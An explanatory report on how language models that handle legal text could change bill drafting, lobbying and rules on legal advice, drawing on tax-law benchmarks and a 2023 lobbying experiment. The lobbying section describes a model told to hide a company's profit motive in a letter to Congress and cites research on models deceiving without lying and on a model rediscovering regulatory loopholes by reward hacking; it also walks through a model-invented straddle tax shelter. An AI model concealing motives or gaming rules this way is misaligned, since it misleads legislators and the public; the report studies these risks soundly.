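# How language models that understand law could change law-making, lobbying and the regulation of legal services

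## How laws are drafted, who lobbies on them, and who may give legal advice

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text and can write and analyze it. Much of the work of making law and advising people about it is also writing and analyzing text. Legislators' staff write bills, companies write to legislators about them, government agencies write detailed rules under the statutes that pass, and lawyers read all of it for their clients. If language models can do a good share of this reading and writing, they could change how societies make and apply law.

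In *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (2023), Nay, Karamardian and colleagues tested a series of OpenAI models on tax questions and found that each new release did better than the last. Extrapolating from that trend, they made an early prediction that models able to "understand" law would affect law-making and require changes to both the regulation of legal services and the governance of AI.

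Any of these three claims could come true without the others. In the paper's fairly mild account of law-making, governments, citizens and researchers could use models to find inconsistent or outdated provisions, and eventually to predict what a new law would do. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023), an essay by the lead author from earlier that year, has a more worried tone and discusses where to draw the line between human and AI influence on policy, and how lobbying disclosure laws should change. On legal services, the later paper argues that policymakers may have to reconsider who is allowed to give legal advice once models can give basic advice on their own. On AI governance, the hope is that a model with a good grasp of law could check its own conduct against the law, or that a second model could check it.

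The best model in the study still did worse than a professional tax lawyer would, and according to the paper, answering clear-cut questions is only a small part of a practising lawyer's work. How widely the prediction applies therefore depends on what the rest of the work is and who does it now. A recent American tax rule known as "no tax on tips" is a convenient example because it went from a campaign speech to a box on a tax form in under two years.

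### From a campaign promise to a tax form

At a rally in Las Vegas in June 2024, Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, promised to end taxes on tips. Kamala Harris endorsed the idea that August. Members of Congress proposed several different ways to write it into law, which *Waiter, Extra Tip, No Tax* (Hajj, 2026) compares. The Tax Free Tips Act treated tips as gifts, exempting them from income tax and from the payroll taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare. The No Tax on Tips Act still counted tips as income but let workers deduct them when calculating income tax. The TIPS Act combined a deduction with an end to the lower minimum wage that employers may pay tipped workers.

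The legal mechanism a tax bill uses can determine whether a taxpayer gains or loses. Hajj gives the example of a hypothetical waitress in Texas, a single mother who earns $30,000 a year, $25,740 of it in tips. The Tax Free Tips Act would have cut her payroll taxes from $2,295 to $326. But it would also have removed her tips from the reported earnings used to calculate two of her tax credits, reducing her yearly refund from $4,236 to $1,718. On these figures, the bill that sounded most generous would have left her about $550 a year worse off.

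Drafting a bill is almost entirely work with text. The drafter has to read the existing code, decide where the new provision goes and find every other provision it affects. In this case Congress put the deduction in a new section 224 of the tax code, and also had to add it to a list in section 63, which defines taxable income. Both chambers of Congress employ nonpartisan lawyers, called legislative counsel, to draft bills for members. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014) reports that the House office had about 50 attorneys. No House rule requires members to have their bills drafted there.

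Legal experts in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write...* (2026) explained that legislators often leave drafting to their staff, and that interest groups and industry lobbyists frequently write proposed legislation, which lawmakers then adopt whole or with few changes. So a legislator who introduces a bill written by a language model is delegating a task that legislators already often delegate. Language models may change who can afford to supply the text, and whether anyone has read it closely.

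Lobbying means trying to influence legislators or officials on a law or rule, usually for a paying client or employer. A restaurant owners' association is lobbying when it sends someone to ask a senator not to change the tipped minimum wage. Lobbying disclosure laws, such as the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, require lobbyists to register and report their clients, issues and spending. If a restaurant chain hires a lobbyist to seek changes to a tax bill, the public can look up the chain's name, the issue and the money involved.

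The National Restaurant Association, the main lobby on tips, denounced the TIPS Act in September 2024 as a "lose-lose-lose proposal" that would cost servers money, force restaurants to cut jobs and raise menu prices. When Senator Ted Cruz introduced a new version of the No Tax on Tips Act in January 2025, the association's *Statement on the Introduction of the No Tax on Tips Act* (2025) called it "sensible legislation". According to Hajj, the association supported this bill because it let restaurants keep both the lower minimum wage and a valuable payroll tax credit, while the TIPS Act would have moved labor costs from customers back to employers. The Daily Herald reported that a smaller group, the Independent Restaurant Coalition, wanted Congress to exempt service charges too, because the proposal left out too many restaurant workers.

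Meanwhile the wording kept changing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the House tax committee's May 2025 text put no limit on the tips a worker could deduct. The version that passed the Senate capped the deduction at $25,000 and, as Restaurant Dive reported, still excluded service charges. A lobbyist has to read each draft for anything that helps or hurts the client, then write a letter, briefing note or replacement wording. A language model could plausibly do much of this. The rest of the job is getting access to legislators and persuading them. The National Restaurant Association (2025) credited the favorable tax provisions in the House bill partly to restaurant owners and employees who "shared compelling stories with House members". Nay concedes in the lobbying essay that campaign donations arguably have more influence than any of the writing tasks it discusses.

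Congress passed the deduction as part of a much larger package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, enacted on July 4, 2025. Members and their staff also read and summarize text at this stage, but bargaining and voting decide the outcome. The resulting statute (a law passed by a legislature) lets workers deduct up to $25,000 in tips a year through 2028. The deduction shrinks for people with incomes above $150,000 ($300,000 for couples filing jointly).

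The statute covers only occupations that "customarily and regularly" received tips before 2025, and Congress told the Treasury Department to determine which ones those were. The Treasury did so in a regulation, a binding rule that a government agency writes under a statute. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, explains in *Occupations That Customarily and Regularly Received Tips; Definition of Qualified Tips* (2026) how its officials and the Treasury's identified the occupations. They consulted dictionaries, labor law and a House committee report, then checked 2023 tax records to see what share of people in each occupation had reported at least $100 in tips.

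They also had to go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's comments before deciding. Both a bartender who objects to a proposed definition of "tip" and a trade association with a legal department can comment. The officials published their proposal on September 22, 2025, took comments for a month, held a telephone hearing and received 322 written comments. They issued the final rule in April 2026.

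IRS (2026) announced that the final list of more than 70 occupations would add visual artists, floral designers and gas pump attendants to those in the proposal. In other cases, officials answered that the statute did not let them make the requested change. For example, several commenters wanted the $25,000 cap to apply to each spouse, but Congress had set one limit without reference to filing status. Nearly everything officials do in such a proceeding involves text. They draft the proposal, read the comments, separate those that raise a point within the agency's power from those that do not, and write a reasoned reply. Outsiders can also add to the officials' reading load with very little effort if a machine writes their comments.

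Lawyers then tell clients what to do. Greenberg Traurig had started before there was a law, describing the House text to its readers while warning that Congress might change it. After the final rule, another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), told employers that for 2026 they must report cash tips in Box 12 of each worker's annual wage statement under the code "TP", and the worker's occupation code in a new Box 14b.

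### Information, advice and the license to give it

A law firm's bulletin of this kind is legal information, which states the law in general terms. Legal advice applies the law to one person's facts. A courthouse leaflet that gives the deadline for answering an eviction suit is information, while looking at a tenant's lease and rent receipts and telling her which defense to raise is advice. US states usually reserve advice to lawyers. Someone who does reserved work without a license commits the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), which each state defines and punishes separately. A typical case would be an unlicensed person who charges a neighbor for drawing up a will.

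Legal information was easier to distinguish from legal advice when it came in leaflets. A person who asks a chatbot about eviction deadlines can add the details of her own lease in the next message, and the reply will probably take them into account. The lawmakers who wrote the older UPL rules did not consider whether such a reply counts as legal advice, or whether anyone is responsible for it.

Many people lack the legal help they need. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite estimates that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one litigant without a lawyer. Nay and colleagues had such people in mind when they suggested that cheaper legal help might justify new rules. Lou and Shin give the best reason for caution. They think people without lawyers are the most likely to describe their problem in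 a way that misleads a model and the least able to notice the resulting error.

### What "understanding law" means

Nay and colleagues put the word "understand" in quotation marks, and others would not apply it to models even then. *LexGenius* (2025), a Chinese-language legal benchmark (a standard set of test questions), concludes that models replicate the form of law "without truly understanding it". In this report, the word refers to how well a model performs a legal task and implies nothing about inner experience. Even in this sense, people use it for at least three different abilities.

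One kind of legal task is answering a question that has a known answer, such as whether the $25,000 cap on tips applies per person or per tax return. It applies per return, and a computer can mark the reply. The tax questions that Nay and colleagues used were of this type. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that most early legal benchmarks were too, and describes a later shift toward having experts judge open-ended legal work.

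Applying law to messy facts is harder. Suppose a waiter writes that his restaurant adds 18% to the bill for large parties and splits the money among the staff, and asks whether he can deduct his share. The IRS says he cannot if customers could not refuse or change the charge. A competent lawyer would ask about that, but the waiter didn't mention it because he had no idea it mattered. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks mostly skip this part of the job, since an expert has already picked out and organized the relevant facts before the model gets the question. They cite 2025 research in which models given incomplete requests silently filled the gaps with assumptions 41.1% of the time. They also ran a small experiment, rewriting multiple-choice law exam questions to resemble what people without lawyers write, and all three models they tried did worse. The experiment is too small to show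 how much worse a model would do with real litigants, but it suggests that exam scores are a poor guide to who can safely rely on one.

The most important ability for law-making is foreseeing how people will use or exploit a new legal text. These predictions cannot be checked against known answers, because nobody has lived under the text yet. For example, if tips are tax-free and wages are not, an employer and a worker both gain by relabeling wages as tips. Congress anticipated this and told the Treasury to prevent it. The Treasury first proposed only to disqualify any tip from a payer that employs the recipient or in which the recipient has a stake. Several commenters thought this too narrow. The final rule excludes any payment that, on all the facts, is really a relabeled wage or fee, and lists warning signs such as a significant shift in how a customer has historically paid a worker. It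 also excludes outright any tip from the worker's own employer, or from a business in which the worker directly holds a stake of roughly five percent or more.

There is some evidence that language models can find loopholes in laws. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, found 2025 models mediocre at this overall, though an OpenAI model produced a tax-avoidance strategy that appeared to be new. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, took 32 real regulations whose loopholes rule-makers had later closed, removed the fixes, and trained a model to score well under the old rules in simulation. The model rediscovered about 61 percent of the loopholes without being told to look for them. Its original training data may have described some of them, since they were on the public record.

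## Tests of language models on tax law

The 2023 prediction came from an experiment with exam questions. Nay and colleagues chose tax law partly because it matters to nearly every household and company, but mostly because it is convenient to test. American tax rules are mainly in the tax code and the Treasury's regulations, so the researchers could gather the relevant law into one searchable collection. Many tax questions also have a single right answer, and reaching it usually takes reading, logic and some arithmetic.

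### The 2023 exam

Developers train language models on much of the internet, which may include published tests and their answers. A model can then score well on those tests from memory. Nay and colleagues avoided this by writing code that generated new questions with random names, facts and numbers. They generated 100 questions of each of seven types, three based on Treasury regulations and four on the tax code. Some were about how a business may classify itself for tax purposes, and others were about how much an employer can deduct when it pays a worker in stock. The method rules out memorized answers, though a model may still have seen many textbook examples of the same rules.

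In one question, Zahra owns property with a "basis" of $33,000. Basis is the amount that the tax code treats as the owner's cost, usually the purchase price, and the taxable gain on a sale is the sale price minus the basis. Zahra dies when the property is worth $41,000 and leaves it to Dylan, who sells it several years later for $37,000. When an owner dies, the heir's basis resets to the market value at the date of death, so Dylan's basis is $41,000 and he has a loss of $4,000. One of the wrong options was a gain of $4,000, which someone who knew only the general rule would get by subtracting Zahra's basis from the sale price. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, applied the reset and chose the right option.

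The researchers tested four OpenAI models released over about three years, from an early GPT-3 model called davinci to GPT-4. They also varied the legal text they gave each model. In some runs, a model got only the question and had to rely on what it had learned in training. In others, a search program added the four passages of law most similar to the question, a technique known as retrieval. To simulate a perfect search, the researchers sometimes supplied the exact provision that settled the question. They also tried adding lecture notes by Sarah Lawsky, a law professor and one of the paper's co-authors.

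In some runs, the researchers also asked the model to reason step by step before answering, or showed it three solved questions of the same type. The experiment produced 28,700 answers, equivalent to 41 passes through the 700 questions. That was too many to mark by hand, so the researchers used GPT-4 to compare each chosen option with the right one. They checked a sample of its marking and found it nearly perfect. It made mistakes mainly when davinci gave several conflicting answers at once.

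Nay and colleagues presented their accuracy figures in charts. Strąk (2024), in *Generative AI as Tax Attorneys*, put accuracy at more than 90% for the questions on regulations and 70% for those on the tax code, presumably for the strongest setups. The choice of model made the most consistent difference to accuracy on both exams.

More relevant legal text improved the answers only slightly on average across the models. GPT-4 did clearly better with the exact provision than with the search results, so the search program must often have missed the passage that mattered. It had been trained to match texts from biomedicine and other fields, but not from law. Solved examples helped GPT-4 a great deal and the weaker models less reliably. Step-by-step reasoning also improved GPT-4's answers, but did not consistently help the other models. The best results came from GPT-4 with the exact provision,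 solved examples and step-by-step reasoning together.

The researchers assumed, without testing any lawyers, that a tax lawyer would answer the exam almost perfectly, and so concluded that even the best setup fell short of one. That setup was also given the right legal provision, which a lawyer answering a client's question would have to find.

GPT-4 did less well on another test that year. Researchers gave it a simplified version of the tax code and a set of made-up cases, and asked it to work out the tax (TaxProf Blog, 2023). It got the exact amount about a third of the time, was off by more than 10% in nearly a quarter of the cases, and often misread the statute. The two tests used different questions, so the gap may have several causes, but the first test's multiple-choice format probably explains some of it. When a model's answer isn't among the options, it has a hint that it made a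 mistake, and an open question gives no such hint.

### Finding ways around the tax code

Calculating Dylan's loss means applying a rule as Congress intended. Tax advisers with wealthy clients often do the harder work of combining rules to produce a result nobody intended. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested models on this work using 36 known tax-avoidance strategies. Of these, 29 came from the IRS's public registry of suspect transactions, and most of the rest came from court decisions and flaws in the 2017 tax law. The public descriptions deliberately leave out the details, so experts had to spend at least nine hours reconstructing each strategy step by step.

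The first task was verification, for which the researchers distinguished "viable" strategies from "correct" ones. A viable strategy has a reasonable basis in the law, which may be enough to spare the taxpayer a penalty, while a correct one would survive in court. Many strategies that people use are viable but not correct, and the taxpayers who use them hope that the IRS never examines their returns.

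Models were good at recognizing strategies that worked. To test whether they could also recognize strategies that failed, the researchers replaced one step in each strategy so that the strategy plainly no longer achieved its goals. An expert would have judged all of the altered strategies unviable.

| Model | Real strategies called viable (of 36) | Altered strategies called viable (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
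| OpenAI o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

Blair-Stanek and colleagues call this tendency to approve "agreement bias". With the first drafts of the altered steps, the models had even assumed facts they weren't given to make a strategy succeed. When asked whether the altered strategies were correct, the three newer models rejected all 36. That result means little because the researchers had kept rewriting the altered steps until the models rejected them.

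The second task was to complete a strategy. The researchers removed one step at a time and asked the models to fill it in. The best result was full marks on slightly over half of the 144 steps.

Inventing a tax strategy from scratch was the hardest task. The researchers gave two somewhat older models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. A tax expert then graded the 72 resulting strategies from 0 to 3. The top grade, for strategies that worked as they stood, went to 11 of o1-preview's 36 and 7 of Claude's 36. It took an expert to identify these. When the researchers had models grade the strategies, the models' grades agreed poorly with the expert's.

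One of o1-preview's successes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund (a pool of investors' money run by a bank) and a "straddle" (a pair of opposite bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and that one bet is down $100,000 and the other is up by the same amount. The fund first closes the losing bet, and $90,000 of the loss goes to the taxpayer. The other investors then pay in more money until the taxpayer's share has dropped to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer must report only $10,000 of the gain. The taxpayer now has a net loss of $80,000 to set against other income, although the two bets cancelled out. Congress had restricted the use of straddles to create artificial losses, but closing both bets within one tax year avoids those restrictions.

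Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no sign that anyone had proposed the strategy before. By November 2025 they were less optimistic that it would work. In an article for the journal *Tax Notes*, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), they called it "probably a loser in court" and thought that anyone using it would likely have to report it to the IRS. In the paper's terms, the strategy may therefore be viable but not correct. They still considered it a "wake-up call" about the risk to tax revenue, because the model had needed only the text of the law, a set of facts and a goal.

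An adviser looking for a gap in tax law tries to find a series of steps that the wording allows and that reduces the client's tax. A legislature that wants to close gaps has to do the same search with imaginary taxpayers, then change the wording that allows the steps. The commenters who warned the Treasury that employers could disguise wages as tips had done this kind of search. A model that gets better at it therefore becomes more useful to both advisers and legislatures.

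Advisers and legislatures can tolerate different mistakes, however. An adviser can make money from a single strategy, even a merely viable one, and discard the rest. A legislature has to find nearly all the serious gaps, and someone has to check each false alarm. A model that approves a third or more of the strategies designed to fail would raise many false alarms, and many of the tax lawyers qualified to check them charge over $1,000 an hour. But a legislature can search for gaps before a bill becomes law, when it can fix them by changing only a few words.

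Blair-Stanek and colleagues want the tax authorities to benefit first. They shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers but published only five, partly to keep the other 31 from people who would use AI to design tax shelters, and partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

### Estonia's untaxed casinos

Some gaps are drafting errors. In December 2025 the Estonian parliament voted to lower the gambling tax from 6% to 4% in half-point steps to attract online casinos. According to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*, the clause for 2026 applied the new 5.5% rate only to "skill games" and left out "games of chance", which the clauses for later years included. Online casinos therefore owed no tax on games of chance for 2026. ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error* reported that the finance ministry had expected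 €27 million from remote gambling that year.

The error came to light in January 2026, and accounts differ on who found it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, credits a member of the public who had built an AI "mistake finder" by telling a chatbot what the program should do. SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) credits Aivar Kokk, a member of parliament, who reported it to the public broadcaster. Kokk may have learned of the error from the person who built the mistake finder, but neither article reports this.

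Stokel-Walker puts the cost at about €2 million a month. Parliament corrected the law in February, and the government encouraged casinos to pay voluntarily for the period in between. ERR News reported that they had paid about €500,000, while the ministry thought it would otherwise have collected about €4 million in the first months of the year. The finance minister blamed the legislators. Parliament's administration dismissed a long-serving adviser over the mistake, and the adviser decided to challenge the dismissal in court, according to SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* (2026). The prime minister, Kristen Michal, encouraged parliament to consider using AI tools to check its bills.

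If Stokel-Walker's account is right, a citizen used a model to find an inconsistency in the law, as Nay and colleagues had expected. This was much easier than inventing a tax shelter, because it only required noticing that the clause for one year lacked words that appeared in the clauses for the next, not understanding how casinos behave. The same check in December would have saved the state several million euros. One success does not show how often such a tool wrongly flags sound wording, and a model that drafts bills can introduce errors of its own.

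### Results by late 2026

Most language models now get similar scores on short tax questions. *TaxEval*, a test by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, uses 1,223 questions that are never published. In the results of September 1, 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 80.38%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 76.94%, only slightly better than the 74.53% of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from November 2024. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have levelled off.

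The ceiling near 80% could partly reflect errors in the answer key rather than limits in what models know about tax. In a sample question from the test, a married man named Michael has an income of $300,000 in 2023, plus $20,000 of taxable interest, $15,000 of tax-free interest and a $40,000 gain on a work of art. The official answer is that he owes $18,280 on his investments, which comes from taxing the taxable interest at 24% ($4,800) and the gain at 28% ($11,200), then adding the 3.8% surtax on investment income ($2,280). But 28% is the maximum rate for gains on collectibles, and a couple with this income is in the 24% bracket. The gain should be taxed at 24%, which brings the total to $16,680, so a model that gave the correct answer would have been marked wrong.

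Models scored much lower on longer written exams. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 115 questions from tax law exams at a German university. These exams require written answers that cite the statute exactly, and they give partial credit for each correct legal statement. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 39% of the points. SteuerLLM, a far smaller model that the researchers had trained on German tax law, came second with 28%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got 22%. Students averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the subject.

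The comparison with students is loose because the students sat separate exams over several years. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the only OpenAI model was a small, cheap one, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The more lasting finding is that special training let a small model beat general models more than twice its size. *TaxPraBen* (2026), which presents a Chinese test, supports the researchers' suspicion of easier exams. The paper argues that existing tests overstate models' practical ability because they reward an understanding of language and neglect the structured output that tax work demands.

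Whether language models have caught up with lawyers depends on the task, and not every comparison measures how well lawyers perform. Nay and colleagues assumed that lawyers perform almost perfectly, whereas a Vals AI study of legal research, published in October 2025, tested a group of lawyers. Legal Tech Monitor (2025) reported that the AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers. The study's score gave 50% of the weight to the accuracy of the answer, 40% to the quality of the sources and 10% to whether the answer was fit to share with a client. The specialized legal tools had trouble with questions that required checking one statute in all 50 states, and ChatGPT did better on those questions. Vals AI's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, said in *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* that even with tools that are 70% accurate, human input on the remaining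 30% is "really valuable".

In the hardest current tests, the model must produce finished work of the kind a lawyer would hand over. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, has built a private set of 120 such tasks, each of which gives the model a folder of documents. In a typical task, the model reads the contracts of a company that is up for sale and writes a report on which of them restrict a change of owner. The model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion on a list.

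In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a run of this benchmark updated on November 19, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first. It met 96.3% of the individual criteria but passed only 27.08% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.25% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5%.

These two kinds of score are compatible. If a task had 35 criteria and a model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 35 about 27% of the time. How good that is depends on who receives the work. A lawyer who knows the field can find and fix one or two omissions in a long report and will probably still save time, but a person without a lawyer would not know that anything was missing.

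### Judgment, disputed facts and invented citations

All of these tests need an answer key or a list of criteria, and much legal work has neither. Nay and colleagues mention that clients also want contextual advice and ethical counsel, which the models of 2023 could not provide as consistently as a lawyer. A test can assess whether a model correctly judges the trust-fund strategy's viability, for example. But whether a particular client should try the strategy, when it would probably lose in court, depends on that client's finances, reputation and appetite for risk, and on what the adviser is willing to be part of.

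Open-ended work is also hard to mark. When Wind and colleagues had three people with a background in tax law grade the same 20 statements from model answers, all three agreed on only 3 of them. An automated grader tracked the average of the human marks fairly well, which supports using it to rank models but is weaker support for using it to decide whether a given answer is right. The Harvey tasks also rely on models as graders.

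The tests mostly leave out disputed facts. The exam question about Zahra states that her property was worth $41,000 when she died. In practice that number would come from an appraisal, and an heir and the IRS might well argue over it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues left out strategies that depend on uncertain valuations because they wanted to test reasoning about legal text. Sometimes a question omits the important fact altogether. A lawyer would ask what Dylan had used the property for, since people cannot deduct a loss on the sale of their own home. In Lou and Shin's terms, tests with tidied facts measure the upper bound of a model's performance, while access to justice depends on the lower bound.

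Older tests could also miss hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. The 2023 exam scored only the chosen option, so a model could get credit for a right answer even if it supported that answer with an imaginary provision. In his own experiments on Polish tax law, Strąk judged o1-preview's legal reasoning to be at a professional level in most respects, but in half of the cases he analyzed, the model hallucinated when discussing court decisions and tax rulings. He concluded that it could assist tax advisers but was not accurate enough to give advice on its own.

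Newer models can still make false statements in otherwise impressive work. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is a separate run of the Harvey tasks that gives no credit for work containing a hallucination serious enough to mislead the reader. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model near the top of the ranking, but it averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. The leader, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met slightly fewer criteria but averaged 0.03 serious hallucinations per task, or about four across the 120 tasks, and scored 20.8%.

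## A 2023 experiment with a language model as corporate lobbyist

Most bills have nothing to do with a lobbyist's client, so the lobbyist first has to find the few that matter a great deal. A tax exam doesn't require this step because the questions are given. In January 2023, some months before the tax study, Nay tested whether a language model could screen bills for a company and then write to Congress about the relevant ones. He presented this as a proof of concept and said that AI could not yet do "anywhere near the bulk" of a lobbyist's job.

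### Matching bills to companies

Nay's main test used text-davinci-003, a model released by OpenAI in November 2022. Each trial paired one bill in Congress with one public company. The model received the bill's title, subject headings and official summary, along with the company's name and the business description from its annual filing with the US stock-market regulator. If the bill's summary was too long to process with the rest, the model shortened it first.

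The instructions told the model that it was a lobbyist and asked whether the bill was "at least somewhat relevant" to the company, meaning that it could affect the company if it became law. The model had to answer yes or no, explain its reasoning step by step, and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Whenever it answered yes, it then followed a second set of instructions to draft a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

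Some of the matches take a little inference. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of legal tests that includes Nay's task, gives the example of the Fly Smart Act and Alaska Air Group, the owner of Alaska Airlines. The bill would have required federal employees to fly coach on most official trips. To see why an airline might care, a reader has to realize that the government sometimes buys more expensive seats.

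### What 75% accuracy was worth

On 485 bill-company pairs, text-davinci-003 agreed with the human-assigned labels 75.1% of the time. The bill was irrelevant to the company in 70.9% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "not relevant" would have scored 70.9%. That makes 70.9% a better baseline than the 50% expected from a coin toss. OpenAI's preceding model, text-davinci-002, scored 52.2%, far below this baseline.

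The newer model beat the always-no program by about four points, or 20 of the 485 pairs. A score near 75% on that many pairs has a standard error of about two points, which is roughly how much the score would typically change if Nay repeated the test on a fresh sample. The lead is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is small and could easily shrink in a second test.

The 23-point gap between the two models is much too large to be due to chance, but it may exaggerate how much better the newer model understood the bills. A model can score lower than it would by always answering no only if its false alarms outnumber the relevant bills it finds, and text-davinci-002 had about 90 more false alarms than relevant bills found. The newer model could therefore have gained many of its points just by answering yes less often.

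Accuracy also hides which mistakes a model makes. The table below shows two invented models that would both have scored 75.1% on Nay's pairs.

| | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant bills found (of 141) | 40 | 120 |
| Relevant bills missed | 101 | 21 |
| False alarms (of 344 irrelevant bills) | 20 | 100 |

Most lobbyists would prefer a model that flags too many bills to one that flags too few. They can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two, while a bill they miss may become law before the client hears of it. In FiscalNote's *The 2026 State of Government Affairs Report* (2026), a survey of 181 people who follow and try to influence policy for a living, 58% said that fear of missing something important was a day-to-day concern, making it the most common one. Nay reported overall accuracy without separating missed bills from false alarms.

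The model's stated confidence was of some use. It gave a figure above 90 for 433 of the 485 pairs and was right on 79% of those. The model was overconfident, though Nay calls it relatively well calibrated, since a well-calibrated model that claims more than 90% confidence should be right more than 90% of the time. By implication, it was right on only about four in ten of the remaining 52 pairs, so a lobbyist could have improved the results by checking those by hand.

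Nay did not test any lobbyists, so there is no human score for comparison. A bill's relevance to a company also doesn't settle whether the company should act, since it may sensibly ignore a bill that has no chance of passing. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020), a paper on training an algorithm to recognize bills that had attracted lobbying, argues that even the most expert humans would struggle to identify them. Predicting whether a bill will pass is also hard with very little information. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of automated policy analysis, the old GPT-3.5 model was given only the titles of 329 US bills and scored 0.55 at predicting which would pass, where guessing scores 0.5.

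### Two letters for a drug company

Nay's example letter concerns Alkermes, which sells drugs for addiction and schizophrenia. The Medicare Negotiation and Competitive Licensing Act of 2019 would have required the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices with manufacturers. If negotiations failed, the bill would have let other companies make the drug through "competitive licensing". The model rated the bill relevant to Alkermes with a confidence of 95, and correctly explained that price negotiation could affect the company's products.

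The model then wrote a letter of support for the bill in the name of Alkermes' general counsel. The letter praised price negotiation and said that competitive licensing would keep prices "in check". The only change it requested was more incentives for drug companies to negotiate. A company that makes its money from patented drugs would normally oppose all of this.

The original instructions already included a request for provisions that would make the bill "better for your company", but the model had failed to identify what would benefit the company. Nay then added that the company generally does not want regulation and seeks to maximize its profits, and asked for substantial changes that would help it do so. Nay also told the model to hide this motive and justify the changes on broader grounds.

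The second letter still claimed full support for the bill's goal, but it asked that Medicare consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when negotiating, which would tend to push prices up. It said the change would make prices "fair and reasonable" and encourage investment in new drugs. It also asked that Medicare consider the cost of getting the drug to patients who cannot afford it, a request vague enough to help either side.

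Nay thought this letter was closer to what the company's lobbyist would write, but it was only one example and nobody graded the letters. Nay also changed several instructions at once, so the example cannot show whether the profit motive, the call for substantial changes or the request for concealment caused the difference. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) later studied this kind of concealment with about 4,500 bill-company pairs.

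The person who wrote the instructions chose the selfish aim and decided to hide it. The model supplied the arguments and the polite tone. If Alkermes had sent the second letter, its lobbyists would have been as responsible for it as if they had written it themselves.

The first letter is harder to attribute to anyone, because nobody at Alkermes wanted to argue for lower drug prices and Nay had not asked for it. Nay mainly worries about AI influencing law in ways that no longer directly extend human intentions, which could also make law a worse guide for AI systems. This could happen if an AI system had goals of its own or, more mundanely, if a company sent out letters nobody had read. Nay expects firms to cut back on human review because automation is cheaper and faster.

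### Later scores on the same task

LegalBench, which Nay co-wrote with many others, contains 162 tasks, most of which legal experts designed or collected. Its version of the lobbying task has 490 test pairs, 145 of them relevant. It also uses a better measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of relevant bills that a model finds and the share of irrelevant bills that it correctly dismisses. A program that always answers no gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so it scores 50%.

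By this measure, text-davinci-003, the model from Nay's experiment, scored 59.1, Anthropic's Claude-1 scored 75.8 and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.7. These figures are not comparable with Nay's 75.1%, but they help to explain it. The score of 59.1 is close to the balanced accuracy of 61 that the invented cautious model in the table would have, and well below the eager model's 78, so text-davinci-003 was probably cautious and missed most of the relevant bills. This inference is rough because Guha and colleagues worded their instructions differently from Nay.

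GPT-4's score, which came within months, supports Nay's expectation of rapid improvement. But GPT-4 would still not have been good at monitoring bills on its own. Suppose it found 80% of relevant bills and correctly dismissed 83% of the others, which would give about the same score. Among 10,000 bills of which 100 mattered to a lobbyist's client, it would find 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag nearly 1,700 others. The task looks easier in Nay's data because almost three in ten pairs were relevant.

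Newer models do better on LegalBench as a whole. Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking of October 13, 2026 covers 151 models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 88.56% and GPT-3.5 near the bottom at 64.37%. The gains have slowed, since the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had already reached 82.21%. The overall score combines many kinds of legal task, most unrelated to lobbying, so it is only indirect evidence that the latest models are better at matching bills to companies. Nay put the labeled pairs online in 2023, so models trained since then may have been trained on the answers.

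The change in cost is easier to judge. Nay gave the models summaries of bills and noted that "more expensive deployments" could use the full text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 84.03% in the Vals AI ranking, costs 20 cents per million input tokens (words or parts of words), so having it read a 75,000-word bill costs about two cents.

### How lobbyists use AI now

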